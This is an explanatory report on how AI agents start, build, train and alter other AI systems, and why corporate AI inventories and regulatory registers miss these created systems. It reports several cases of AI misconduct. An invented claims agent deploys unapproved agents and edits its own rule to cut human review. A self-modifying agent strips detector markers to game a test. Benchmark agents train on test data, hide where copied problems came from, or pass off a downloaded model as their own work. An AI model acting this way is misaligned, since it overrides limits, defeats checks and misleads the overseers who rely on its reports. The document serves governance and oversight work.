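# AI systems that create or modify other AI systems: why inventories miss them and how governance can cover them

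## What the problem is and the terms needed to follow it

AI agents are software systems that use a trained model to plan a task, act on the plan through tools such as a code editor or a payment system, and continue until the task is complete. Some can also create or modify AI systems. An agent can start further agents to share its work, write and deploy a new agent, train a model, or change its own instructions. Companies and regulators keep track of AI mostly through lists, and a system usually gets onto a list because a person decided to build or buy it and filled in a form. When an agent creates a system, there may be no such decision or form, so the system can run with no entry, no named owner and no risk assessment. This can happen in any organisation that deploys agents, including AI companies whose agents help to build the next models.

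In an invented example, an insurer buys an AI agent to handle claims. The risk committee reviews it, approves it and enters it in the company's list of AI systems as one medium-risk claims agent owned by the head of claims. The agent reads each claim, compares it with the policy and drafts a decision. It also has permission to run code and deploy software to the company's cloud account, because the claims team wanted it to build its own scripts for cleaning up scanned documents.

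Over the next few months the claims agent does four things that no employee requests or approves. It starts a separate agent for each claim file, which reads that one file, reports back and stops. It writes a fraud-checking agent and deploys it to the cloud account, where it runs every night and puts suspicious claims on hold. It fine-tunes a small, freely available model on the insurer's past claims to produce a classifier that sends each incoming claim to a fast or slow queue. Finally, it rewrites a line in its own standing instructions that required a human adjuster's opinion whenever two documents conflict. The line now requires that opinion only when more than €2,000 is at stake.

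The insurer's list still shows one medium-risk system, owned by the head of claims. That entry was accurate on the day the committee approved it.

The insurer is ahead of most real firms in connecting agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, drew on consultations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups around mid-2026. It found that few organisations deliberately connect several agents. Coding was the exception, because commercial coding tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

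### Models, systems and agents

A model is a trained network that turns inputs into outputs. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training gradually adjusts to improve the outputs. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as an insurer's old claims. This changes the model's behaviour without the cost of training a new one from scratch.

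An AI system is a model together with the instructions, tools, memory and software that put it to use. One model can drive many AI systems. The insurer's claims agent, the agents for single files and the fraud-checking agent may all call the same model from the same supplier, but they are different systems because they have different instructions and permissions and affect customers differently. A list of models alone would miss the fraud-checking agent, because no new model came with it.

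An agent is an AI system that works in a loop: it plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this loop as an agent. The insurer's classifier is not an agent by that test, because it only takes in a claim and outputs a queue label. It can still do damage, since a claimant in the slow queue waits longer for money, but a rule that covered only agents would not apply to it.

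A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to carry out part of a task. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) describes the usual arrangement in programming, in which the sub-agent works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and returns its results to a "parent agent". *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found five that can start sub-agents. In at least one of these, the language model determines when to start a sub-agent, what task to assign it and when to collect the results, so no person has to start the sub-agent.

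The insurer's agents for single files fit this description. If the claims agent crashed halfway through a batch, some of them might keep running without it. Reid and colleagues describe this failure as one in which sub-agents continue "invisibly and ungoverned". The fraud-checking agent is different because it has its own job and schedule, and it would keep holding claims even if someone deliberately switched off the claims agent.

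All of these, including the classifier, are created systems, which are AI systems or models that another AI system started, built or trained. The claims agent is their parent system, the system that created them. It is also an altered system, which is any existing AI system whose weights, instructions, tools, memory or permissions an AI system has changed. The claims agent made such a change to itself when it rewrote the line about human adjusters.

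Alterations can be harder to spot than a rewritten instruction. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a small function to send emails directly, bypassing the email tool that the organisation controls. The agent keeps its name, model and purpose, but it can now do something its designers did not foresee. The paper calls self-modification "an emerging rather than universal concern", because most agents now in company use cannot run code without constraints. The insurer's agent, however, can do so.

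The difference between creating a system and altering one is sometimes small. The claims agent trained a separate copy of a model for a new task, so the insurer has a created system. If the agent had instead fine-tuned the model behind an existing tool and left the tool in place, the insurer would have an altered system, possibly with the same effect on customers.

### Inventories and registers

An inventory is an organisation's own list of its AI systems, with their owners, uses and risk ratings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the playbook for its AI risk management framework, describes it as an organised database that may hold system documentation, incident response plans, links to source code and the names of contacts. With a usable inventory, staff can quickly find out how many models the organisation has deployed or how many users those models affect.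 The insurer's staff would quickly get wrong answers to both questions. NIST prefers inventories that cover every model or system, because a partial one may not provide the value of a full one.

A register is a list, kept by or for a regulator or other outside body, in which organisations must enter their systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the European Union has created such a duty for a narrow group, the providers of high-risk systems listed in an annex to its AI Act. An organisation will probably fill in the register from its own inventory, so a system missing from the inventory is likely to be missing from the register too, and the regulator is even less likely than the organisation to notice.

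### What visibility means

In AI governance, visibility means knowing which systems exist, what they are allowed to do, who is responsible for them and what they did. It differs from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output.

Visibility in this sense comes from Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who defined it in *Visibility into AI Agents* as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They drew on the ways people already monitor those who act for them, such as staff reviews and financial audits, and assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as equivalents for AI. In their view, agents that a company uses only internally need visibility too.

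They also foresaw the insurer's trouble, at a time when, by their own account, agents sometimes struggled with simple tasks. An agent could call copies of itself, they wrote, or train, fine-tune or otherwise program another agent. Stopping the first agent might then require stopping the others as well, and they knew of no method for determining when an agent had created one. (They use "sub-agent" for all such offspring, more broadly than the definition above.)

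People who do this work inside companies ask similar questions. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and domain experts. Nearly all agreed that an organisation first has to know what agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. The sample is small, and Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance tools, so the interviews are better evidence of what practitioners want than of what would help them.

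For the insurer's fraud-checking agent, the four parts of visibility fail to different degrees. Nobody knows that the agent exists. What it may do depends on permissions passed on by the claims agent, which the committee had granted for cleaning up scanned documents. Reid and colleagues hold that each agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions. The head of claims owns the parent system and so arguably answers for everything it makes, but cannot supervise a system they have never heard of. What the agent did is the best-documented part, because the cloud account probably keeps logs, though these might show only increased activity on the claims agent's account.

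Visibility informs action but does not reduce harm by itself. Chan and colleagues note in their conclusion that even when someone fully understands an agent's activities, the people it harms may lack the power to intervene. In *Governing AI Agents*, a study of what the law and economics of human agents can contribute, Kolt (2025) observes that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them, although it may change how an agent behaves. Even if the insurer had a perfect record of its fraud-checking agent, including every claim on hold, honest customers would still wait for their money until someone with the authority to switch the agent off read the record and acted on it.

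The means of recording what agents do seem to be ahead of the means of stepping in when something goes wrong. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reports an audit of 63 public artefacts of agent infrastructure, in which traces of an agent's actions were far easier to inspect than the arrangements for recovering from an error or contesting a result. The audit covered only what outsiders can see, so it may have missed controls in some products. Elsayed and Jones surveyed 370 executives, of whom 76.1 per cent rated audit trails critical or highly critical and 80.2 per cent said the same of automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy. The two are hard to separate in practice, because an organisation can only attach a safeguard to an agent, or test whether the safeguard works, once it knows that the agent exists.

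### Why this differs from staff using unapproved tools

Companies already worry about AI that is missing from their inventories, usually because staff adopted it without asking. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey from the same year in which 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents at work, while only a fifth had a set procedure for taking agents out of service. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and the paper treats the figures as rough. Elsayed and Jones describe "agent sprawl", in which employees with no technical training build agents in low-code applications, sometimes thousands in one company.

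In such cases an employee chose to sign up for a service or build an agent, and probably left a trace that companies know how to look for, such as an expense claim or a colleague who remembers. The company can write a policy, train people to follow it, and ask them what they use. Asking would achieve nothing at the insurer, because every employee could truthfully reply that they had built nothing and bought nothing beyond the approved claims agent. The 82 per cent figure does not show how common the insurer's situation is, because it counts all unapproved agents together, whether an employee or another agent started them.

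Created systems differ in how much a person chose them. Developers often write a sub-agent's specification in advance, and *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* counted 450 sub-agents in 131 code repositories. In these cases, a person designed the role, and the parent agent at most decides when to use it. The fraud-checking agent involved less human choice. Even if the head of claims had given the claims agent the goal of cutting fraud losses, nobody would have decided that the company should run a second agent with access to customer files.

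The common law of agency has long dealt with the human version of this question. Kolt explains that an agent can typically appoint a subagent in only two situations: when the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal has communicated, that the principal consents, or when an emergency requires action to protect the principal and the two cannot communicate. A human claims handler who hired a fraud investigator on the insurer's account would have to show that one of these applied. The insurer faced no emergency, so the question is whether it consented, and the committee approved an agent that could deploy code without considering whether that included deploying other agents. Kolt thinks the rule could possibly be adapted to AI agents, but doubts that agency law can offer a complete answer once agents delegate to other agents on a wide scale.

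## How AI systems start, build, train and alter other AI systems

The insurer's claims agent started sub-agents, built a fraud-checking agent, trained a classifier and rewrote part of its own instructions. Real agents have done all four, mostly in coding tools and research experiments. The results last for different lengths of time and leave evidence in different places. For example, a search of the insurer's cloud account for running programs would find the fraud-checking agent but not the rewritten instructions.

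### Starting sub-agents

An agent can start a sub-agent with only a task description and permission to call the function that starts one. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools. It opens a new session for the sub-agent and passes on the task. The sub-agent usually runs on a model that the organisation already uses, so nobody has to buy, download or train anything. Most of these sessions end when the sub-agent returns its result.

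The five coding agents that *Inside the Scaffold* found with this ability differ in how much control they give the model. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, gives it the most. It has separate tools for starting a sub-agent, sending it more input, waiting for it, resuming it and closing it, so the model can keep one sub-agent through several rounds of work. In OpenCode, an open-source agent, the model only picks from roles such as "plan" and "explore", whose permissions the developers set in advance. A role's name doesn't reliably show what the role can do. For example, the planning agent loses most of its file-editing tools but can still change files from the command line.

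Cline, which runs inside a code editor, has two simple tools for handing over a task. Google's Gemini CLI runs each sub-agent in a separate loop with its own deadline and, when time runs out, gives it one last turn to submit its results.

OpenHands, the fifth, is the only one of these designs that the study describes as logging delegation automatically. It stores everything an agent does as a stream of events that it never edits. Handing a task to a sub-agent is one of those events, so it enters the parent's history without extra logging code. Codex CLI and OpenCode also save their sessions, and the call that starts a sub-agent should appear there too, though perhaps as one tool call among hundreds. Developers keep these logs to replay or resume sessions, and nothing in them reaches a company's inventory unless someone connects the two.

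The study examined 13 open-source agents, each at a fixed version, and left out closed products such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Its finding that five of the 13 can start other agents is therefore not an estimate of the share of all agents in use that can.

### Building new agents

An agent that can write, save and run code can also write another agent. The new agent is a program that runs as long as its files and schedule remain in place. Creating it does not change the weights of the model it calls.

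*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) turned this into a search method. A "meta agent" writes a new agent in code, tests it on a set of problems and stores it in an archive with its score. It then consults the archive before writing the next one. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an agent's own code. Each round takes a coding agent from the archive, has it change its own program, and tests the changed version on programming tasks. Versions that still work join the archive and can be modified in later rounds. The score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent while the model's weights stayed fixed. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites the system as a demonstration of recursive self-improvement in coding agents.

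The researchers in such an experiment built the archive to store every version with its parent. Even so, agents could interfere with the evidence. In a test meant to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had never run, a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on. An ordinary company would have no such archive, and the traces would be source files, a deployment record and a rise in calls to the model supplier.

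A new scaffold can greatly change what the same model can do. When Rank and colleagues tested how well agents could train other models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 per cent in Codex CLI but 7.7 per cent in OpenCode, barely above the score of the untrained models. The effect is not universal, since Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and Claude Code. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the same test but gave agents written procedures and scripts for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.21 to 26.94 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.13 to 19.58. People wrote these scaffolds, but one written by an agent could have a similar effect. The insurer could therefore know which model its fraud-checking agent calls and still not know what the agent can do.

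### Training models

Developers make a language model in two stages. Pre-training on a very large amount of text produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant, mainly by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers or by rewarding it for correct ones (reinforcement learning). In the experiments described here, agents carry out the second stage, because it costs much less than the first and a test score shows whether it worked. The agent needs a starting model, training examples and a graphics processor (GPU). It produces a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that lasts until someone deletes it and that anyone with access can copy.

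#### PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues gave each agent a base model, a target test, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours. The agents got no training data or starter code, and each had to submit a trained checkpoint. The four base models were small, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights. The seven tests covered school mathematics, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling (turning a request into a correctly formed call to a software tool).

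Agents could choose any method and any data, but they could not train on the test questions, change the evaluation code or fine-tune any model except the assigned one. A language model judge checked for cheating, and a flagged run received the untrained model's score.

In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 23.2 per cent across the 28 combinations of model and test. The base models averaged 7.5 per cent without post-training, and the official versions, which the models' own developers had post-trained, averaged 51.1 per cent. The average weights each test in inverse proportion to the official version's gain over the base model, so graduate-level science, with a gain of about 28 points, counts three times as much as function calling, with a gain of about 84.

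Part of the agents' improvement came from better formatting. Base models often give a correct answer in the wrong format, and they scored 18.1 per cent without further training when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach around 30 per cent fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, but thought that approaching 50 per cent would require harder methods.

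Agents did much better on some narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on function calling, against 67 per cent for Google's official version. The comparison favours the agent, since Google was making a general assistant and the agent only had to do well on one test. But most companies that train a small model also want it for a single job. The insurer's classifier only has to sort claims into two queues, so the function-calling result is probably a better guide than the overall average to what the claims agent could achieve.

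The work is also cheap. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised Gemma-3-4B's score on the programming test from 0 to 37.3 per cent in nine hours and 20 minutes. The run cost $4.62 in model fees and, at the rental prices Rank and colleagues assumed, at most about $30 for the GPU. Few finance departments would question that amount in a monthly cloud bill.

#### Where the scores stand now

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored 9.9 per cent on this benchmark. In November 2026 *TrainExplorer* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 36.23 and reported 39.02 for its own system, which runs on the model GLM-5.2. The official versions remain well ahead, at 51.14. *TrainExplorer*'s system splits the work among several agents. One collects possible training methods from a library of more than 300 papers, and others choose the next experiment, write and run the code, and analyse the result.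 Each experiment changes only one component, so that a change in the score can be attributed to that component.

Small gaps between these scores mean little because the same model's score varies between papers. GPT-5.4 scores 19.0 in *TrainExplorer*, 20.2 in the original benchmark paper, 23.2 in Yu and colleagues' baseline and 26.2 in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), perhaps because hardware and settings differed. TrainExplorer's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is smaller than that spread. The rise from 23 to the high thirties is larger than the spread, and it exceeds the level that Rank and colleagues thought agents could reach by teaching models to follow the required format.

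An agent does not need a frontier model to train other models. RSI-Dojo took an open-weight model with 35 billion weights, which anyone can download, and fine-tuned it on records of post-training work. The model then scored 29.95, slightly above GLM-5.2 in the same comparison. A company, or an agent with access to its servers, could run such a model on local hardware, and no outside supplier would have a log of its use.

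These scores also don't include the newest models. In *AutoMaster*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra as the agent, on different tests. The agent wrote short instructions, called skills, for a teacher model from DeepSeek and recorded the teacher at work. It then selected 512 recordings and fine-tuned a smaller student model on them, with up to five rounds to improve the result. The students scored 1.42 to 8.99 percentage points higher than students fine-tuned on 512 randomly chosen successful recordings of the same teacher working without the skills. The agent is the parent system, but much of the student's behaviour comes from the teacher, so a record that named only the agent would be incomplete.

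#### How agents go about training

A single assignment can produce many models. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. Agents started training 5,111 times across 900 of those runs, an average of 5.7 times in each. The benchmark scores only the checkpoint the agent submits. In a company, the other checkpoints might stay on a disk, where another program could load them.

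The agents rarely changed strategy. Lim and colleagues found that the strategy changed from one training attempt to the next in only 74 of 3,557 cases, or 2.1 per cent. When they added an evaluator agent, the main agent adopted all 22 of its suggestions about details and none of the 21 about strategy. A single human instruction to switch strategy midway raised the score by up to 17.44 points compared with letting the agent continue alone. The low rate of switching may be a weakness of particular scaffolds, since TrainExplorer, which plans several strategies in advance, switched in 37.5 per cent of cases.

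An agent's preferred training method affects which files it leaves behind. Claude Code mostly started by retraining all of a model's weights, while Codex CLI mostly started with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights that can be stored as an add-on to the original model. A search for files large enough to hold a full model could miss such an add-on.

Agents still struggle to improve a model in several areas at once. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents choose training data for mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science together, over five rounds. The agents saw scores on one set of tests, and the researchers measured the final result on another set that the agents never saw. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised scores by an average of 2.3 percentage points. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model,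 the visible scores peaked before the last round, so further training often made the model worse.

The averages also hid losses. With Claude Code, one Qwen model gained 6.9 points in code and lost 4.4 in mathematics. An agent that tests a new model only on the assigned task would miss such a loss, and so would anyone who relied on the agent's report.

#### What training leaves behind

Training leaves more evidence than the other routes: weight files, scripts, downloaded data and hours of GPU use. Some systems also keep a deliberate record. AutoTrainess requires the agent to log the starting checkpoint, data, method, result and next step after every round. AutoMaster links each checkpoint to its test results, its training data and the skills that guided the teacher. Keeping a log also helps the agent. When Yu and colleagues removed the logging and planning procedures from AutoTrainess, the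 score on one base model fell from 32.6 to 24.1, though the experiment does not separate the two effects.

However, a record that the agent writes itself can be wrong. In PostTrainBench, the judge flagged 23 cases in which agents had trained on test material. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. Kimi K2.5 labelled copied test problems as synthetic examples, and in one case Opus 4.6 renamed functions, which hid where the problems came from. Kimi K2.5 also submitted a ready-made model after its own training had failed, and disclosed this only in a comment inside a script. Anyone who relied on the submission alone would have recorded the downloaded model as newly trained.

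Newer models still have this problem. Lim and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 for their own experiments because Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave erratic results or contaminated the training data, for example with test questions.

### Altering existing systems

An agent can alter a system without changing its weights, often by editing a text file. Before a session begins, the scaffold gathers the instructions, notes and tool descriptions that the model will read. Editing any of them can change what the system does from then on.

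#### Instructions and memory

According to *Inside the Scaffold*, Cline and Gemini CLI both have tools that let the model write lasting instructions for itself. Cline saves them as rule files in the project, and Gemini CLI adds them to a file called GEMINI.md. Later sessions load these files automatically, so a developer who returns to the project a week later may be working with an agent that follows different rules. Codex CLI updates its memory in the background, where one model extracts points from recent sessions and a sub-agent merges them, without the main model choosing what to remember. The sub-agent therefore regularly alters the agent that created it.

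An agent in one product can also alter an agent in another. Cline reads instruction files written for other coding tools, as well as AGENTS.md, which several tools share. If a different agent edits one of these files, Cline will load the new text in its next session, even though nobody has changed Cline itself.

An agent's working instructions can change even when no file does. Long sessions outgrow the context window, so scaffolds shorten or summarise the earlier text, and a rule can be lost. Rank and colleagues describe a probable example. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rules did not allow it to generate training data through OpenAI's paid interface. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway, most likely because the rule was no longer in its context. The rule was still in the evaluation script, so an auditor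 comparing files would have found nothing wrong.

#### Skills, tools and permissions

AutoMaster's skills show how added text can change a model's behavior. In one example, the teacher model repaired a program that sometimes froze. It succeeded both with and without a skill, but only with the skill did it test the repair beyond the default setting. Student models that learned from recordings of the teacher using skills kept their advantage when tested without the skills in the prompt. An instruction that begins as text can therefore end up in another model's weights, and deleting the text will not remove it from them.

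An agent's tools may change during a single task. Codex CLI rebuilds the list of available tools every time it calls the model, adding any that have become available since the last call. The model can also request wider access to the computer during a session. A second model scores the risk of individual actions and blocks the most dangerous, but this is different from checking whether the agent now has more access than the people who approved it intended.

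#### What alterations leave behind

How much evidence an alteration leaves depends heavily on the system's design. OpenHands keeps the original events when it shortens a session, whereas Aider, another coding agent, overwrites older messages with a summary. Version control, which programmers use to record changes to files, can show when an instruction changed and which account changed it, but only if the file is under version control and the agent has its own account. Unless some system saved the earlier text of the claims agent's instructions, the insurer can see the €2,000 threshold but can't tell that an agent put it there.

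| Route | How long the result lasts | Trace it usually leaves | Do weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a sub-agent | Usually one task; longer if the parent keeps it open or stops without closing it | A call in the parent's session log, which OpenHands records automatically | No |
| Building a new agent | Until someone removes its code or stops its schedule | Source files, a deployment record and calls to a model | No |
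| Training a model | Until someone deletes the checkpoint and every copy | Weight files, scripts, downloaded data and GPU use; sometimes an experiment log | Yes |
| Altering instructions, memory, skills, tools or permissions | From part of one session to indefinitely | A changed file or a line in a session log; sometimes nothing | No |

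## What an AI inventory records, and why created systems drop out of it

None of the evidence the claims agent left behind reached the insurer's inventory, because inventory entries come from the approval paperwork that begins when someone buys a product or starts a project.

### From purchase to retirement

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework covers inventories in GOVERN 1.6. In the accompanying playbook, NIST recommends written policies on how to create and maintain the inventory, who is responsible for it, which systems it includes and what each entry contains. NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards, so these details may change.

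The insurer's entry for its claims agent followed the usual sequence. The purchase request triggered the entry, and the risk committee named the head of claims as the agent's owner and stated its purpose as drafting decisions on claims. The committee then rated the agent's risk as medium. NIST describes a typical rating method, which is to multiply the estimated impact of a failure by its likelihood and place the result on a scale such as red, amber and green. The owner should now review the entry at set intervals, and when the insurer stops using the agent, someone should withdraw its access and close the entry.

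The last step can fail even for systems that people chose and approved. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) describes agents whose tool permissions outlast their intended use. The paper also compares a bare registry with fuller controls, but only in a simulation with assumed incident and detection rates, so the results are not evidence of how registries perform in real hospitals.

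NIST published a table that matches its own framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The table pairs the framework's inventory provision with five items in the standard on documenting resources: a general item, and one each for data, tools, computing systems and people. It pairs the framework's provision on retirement with an item on operating and monitoring a system. A company that relied on this mapping could document the claims agent thoroughly, including its cloud account, and still not record what the agent had deployed there.

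Banks have long kept inventories as part of model risk management, the checks they apply to the quantitative models behind their business decisions. In April 2026 three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators call it common practice to keep comprehensive information on every model in use or under development. In most cases they also expect banks to validate a model, or assess whether it performs as intended, before first using it. But in a footnote they exclude generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must work out suitable controls for those systems through their own risk management.

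The guidance doesn't apply to the insurer. If a large US bank's agent had done the same things, the claims agent and the fraud-checking agent would be outside the guidance's scope. The classifier might be inside it, because the guidance still covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, and a model that only outputs a queue label arguably qualifies. The bank could follow the guidance fully by validating and recording the classifier, without recording the agent that trained it.

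The exclusion matters less than it would in a binding rule, because the regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, though they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices. But Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that the exclusion has made a bad situation worse, since regulators already had no shared vocabulary for agent risk and little ability to compare agents across banks. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of one of the three agencies. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026), the agencies intend to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. They had not yet done so when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared on 9 July.

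### Where created systems drop out

#### No human trigger

The claims agent deployed the fraud-checking agent with a command it already had permission to run. There was no purchase order, project code or request for approval, so the insurer's process never began. A stricter form wouldn't have helped, because nobody had a reason to open one.

#### The wrong unit of counting

The insurer lists products, and it bought only one. A list of models might include the classifier, but it would omit the fraud-checking agent and the rewritten instructions.

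Hsu and colleagues propose counting deployments. They identify each deployment by its model and version, harness, tools, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner, and the time when that combination was in force. The fraud-checking agent would then be a separate deployment, and the claims agent arguably became a different one when it changed its instructions.

This unit is closer to the source of the risk, but it produces a much longer list. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform. Hsu and colleagues note that the set of agents on such platforms changes continuously.

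#### No owner

An inventory form has a required field for the owner's name. Software could fill in the head of claims' name from the parent system's entry, but the fraud-checking agent would still have no one able to stop it. Some of the practitioners whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed feared agents that keep giving themselves tasks and have no clear human owner to switch them off. The problem is worse with an orphaned agent, because even the parent system that could have identified it has stopped running.

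#### Changes that reopen nothing

A review usually starts on a scheduled date or when someone submits a change request. There was no scheduled review or change request when the claims agent's new €2,000 threshold took effect, so the agent's risk rating is still based on the assumption that a human adjuster looks at every claim with conflicting documents.

NIST advises organisations to link impact assessments to the frequency of system updates, and it acknowledges that a system's risk level can change during its life. But this advice only works if someone recognises the change as an update, and an edited text file may not look like one. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent can move outside its intended limits without anyone in the institution deciding that it should. Their examples are a supplier's new model version, a longer list of tools and different credentials.

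#### Timing

Many organisations try to correct their inventories with a periodic census, in which staff or software list whatever is running. A census doesn't need a person to trigger the entry for each system, so it can catch some systems that the approval process missed, though how many depends on how long those systems last.

### What a 90-day census would see

Suppose the claims agent starts 500 sub-agents a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and each lives for two hours. Two hours is one twelfth of a day, so the average number running at any moment is

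500 × 2/24 ≈ 42.

Over 90 days the agent starts 500 × 90 = 45,000 sub-agents. If the insurer takes one census in that period, it will find about 42 of them, or 0.09 per cent.

The share of sub-agents that a census records is their lifetime divided by the interval between censuses, here two hours divided by 2,160 hours. It does not depend on how many sub-agents the insurer starts. A daily census would raise the share to 8.3 per cent, and the insurer would need a census every two hours to record each sub-agent once.

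A single census's result also depends on the time of day. If the claims agent started all 500 during an eight-hour working day, a census at midday would find about 125. A census at midnight would find none, and its readers might conclude that the claims agent works alone.

Longer-lived systems are easier to catch. A census that included scheduled jobs would find the fraud-checking agent, but on average 45 days after deployment. Until then, the agent would hold customers' claims every night. No census of running systems would show the rewritten instruction, however long it lasted.

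### Coverage by count and by risk

Missing one fraud-checking agent may matter more than missing 99.9 per cent of the sub-agents, although in a simple count every agent has equal weight. The fraud-checking agent can delay payment to any customer, whereas each sub-agent reads one file and stops.

Coverage can instead be measured by giving each system a weight for its risk, perhaps using NIST's product of impact and likelihood, and dividing the recorded weight by the total. Suppose an organisation has 100 recorded systems of weight 1 and five unrecorded systems of weight 20. Its inventory covers 95 per cent of its systems (100 of 105) but 50 per cent of its risk (100 of 200 units). An executive who saw only the 95 per cent figure would probably think the inventory almost complete.

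Coverage by count can also greatly understate how much of the risk an inventory covers. If the same 100 recorded systems existed alongside 45,000 unrecorded sub-agents, each with a risk weight of 0.001, coverage would be 0.2 per cent by count and 69 per cent by risk. Recording every sub-agent would greatly increase coverage by count, but the effort might be better spent on finding a single high-risk system.

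However, an organisation cannot calculate its coverage by risk directly, because nobody has assessed the systems it doesn't know about. It could estimate its coverage by searching one department thoroughly and assessing the risk of the systems it finds. NIST's minimum standard, an inventory limited to high-risk systems, has a similar problem, because staff can't tell which systems are high-risk until they have found and assessed them.

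Adding up weights also assumes that systems fail independently. The sub-agents share a model and a set of instructions, so one flaw could affect all 45,000. The Federal Reserve and other regulators advise banks to assess both the risk of each model and the aggregate risk that comes from shared data, assumptions or methods. Someone reading an inventory with thousands of separate low-risk entries could miss the aggregate risk unless the entries also showed what the systems had in common.

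### How many organisations keep an inventory

Surveys suggest that most organisations lack an up-to-date list of even the agents that people set up. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey, commissioned by the identity software company Strata, in which 21 per cent of organisations had a registry of agents that updates in real time. Another 32 per cent had records that do not update in real time, 32 per cent planned to build a registry within a year, 8 per cent had none and 9 per cent were unsure. Only 28 per cent could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their computing environments.

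IBM, which sells software for managing agents, similarly reports that 18 per cent of organisations keep a current and complete inventory of their AI agents, citing its research institute. The Dubai Future Foundation's *AI in Motion* (2026), a joint report with IBM, also gives 18 per cent, but for a complete inventory of AI in general. If both figures come from the same survey question, one of the sources describes it wrongly.

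The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of organisations had found unknown agents, based on a survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells tools for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In their responses, 68 per cent reported high confidence that they could see their agents. If both percentages refer to all respondents, at least half were confident and had also found an agent they didn't know about. The two findings can be consistent, since a team with good search tools will find more agents and may have reason to feel confident.

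Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments, which 51 per cent named. These environments are probably where an agent with permission to run code would deploy another agent, but the published results do not count such cases separately.

The total number of agents is also uncertain, partly because surveys may count different things. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives, who expected their companies to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027. The insurer's claims agent would start more sub-agents than that in four days, so the executives presumably meant agents that stay in place. Seventy per cent of the executives said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it.

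### Why a parent's test results may not hold

A system with no record has probably not been tested either. Several experiments suggest that the insurer cannot safely assume the committee's tests of an approved parent system also cover the new one, even when nobody intended the new system to behave differently.

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) examined the effects of training models to be better agents using only harmless examples of web navigation and code generation. The training raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, by 20 per cent on web tasks. But the tuned models also became more likely to carry out harmful requests, and some completed tasks such as illegal file sharing. The same thing happened with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose weights are not public.

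An agent that trained such a model and checked only its success rate would report an improvement. The agent's test does not measure the loss, as with the model that gained in code and lost in mathematics, but here the loss affects safety.

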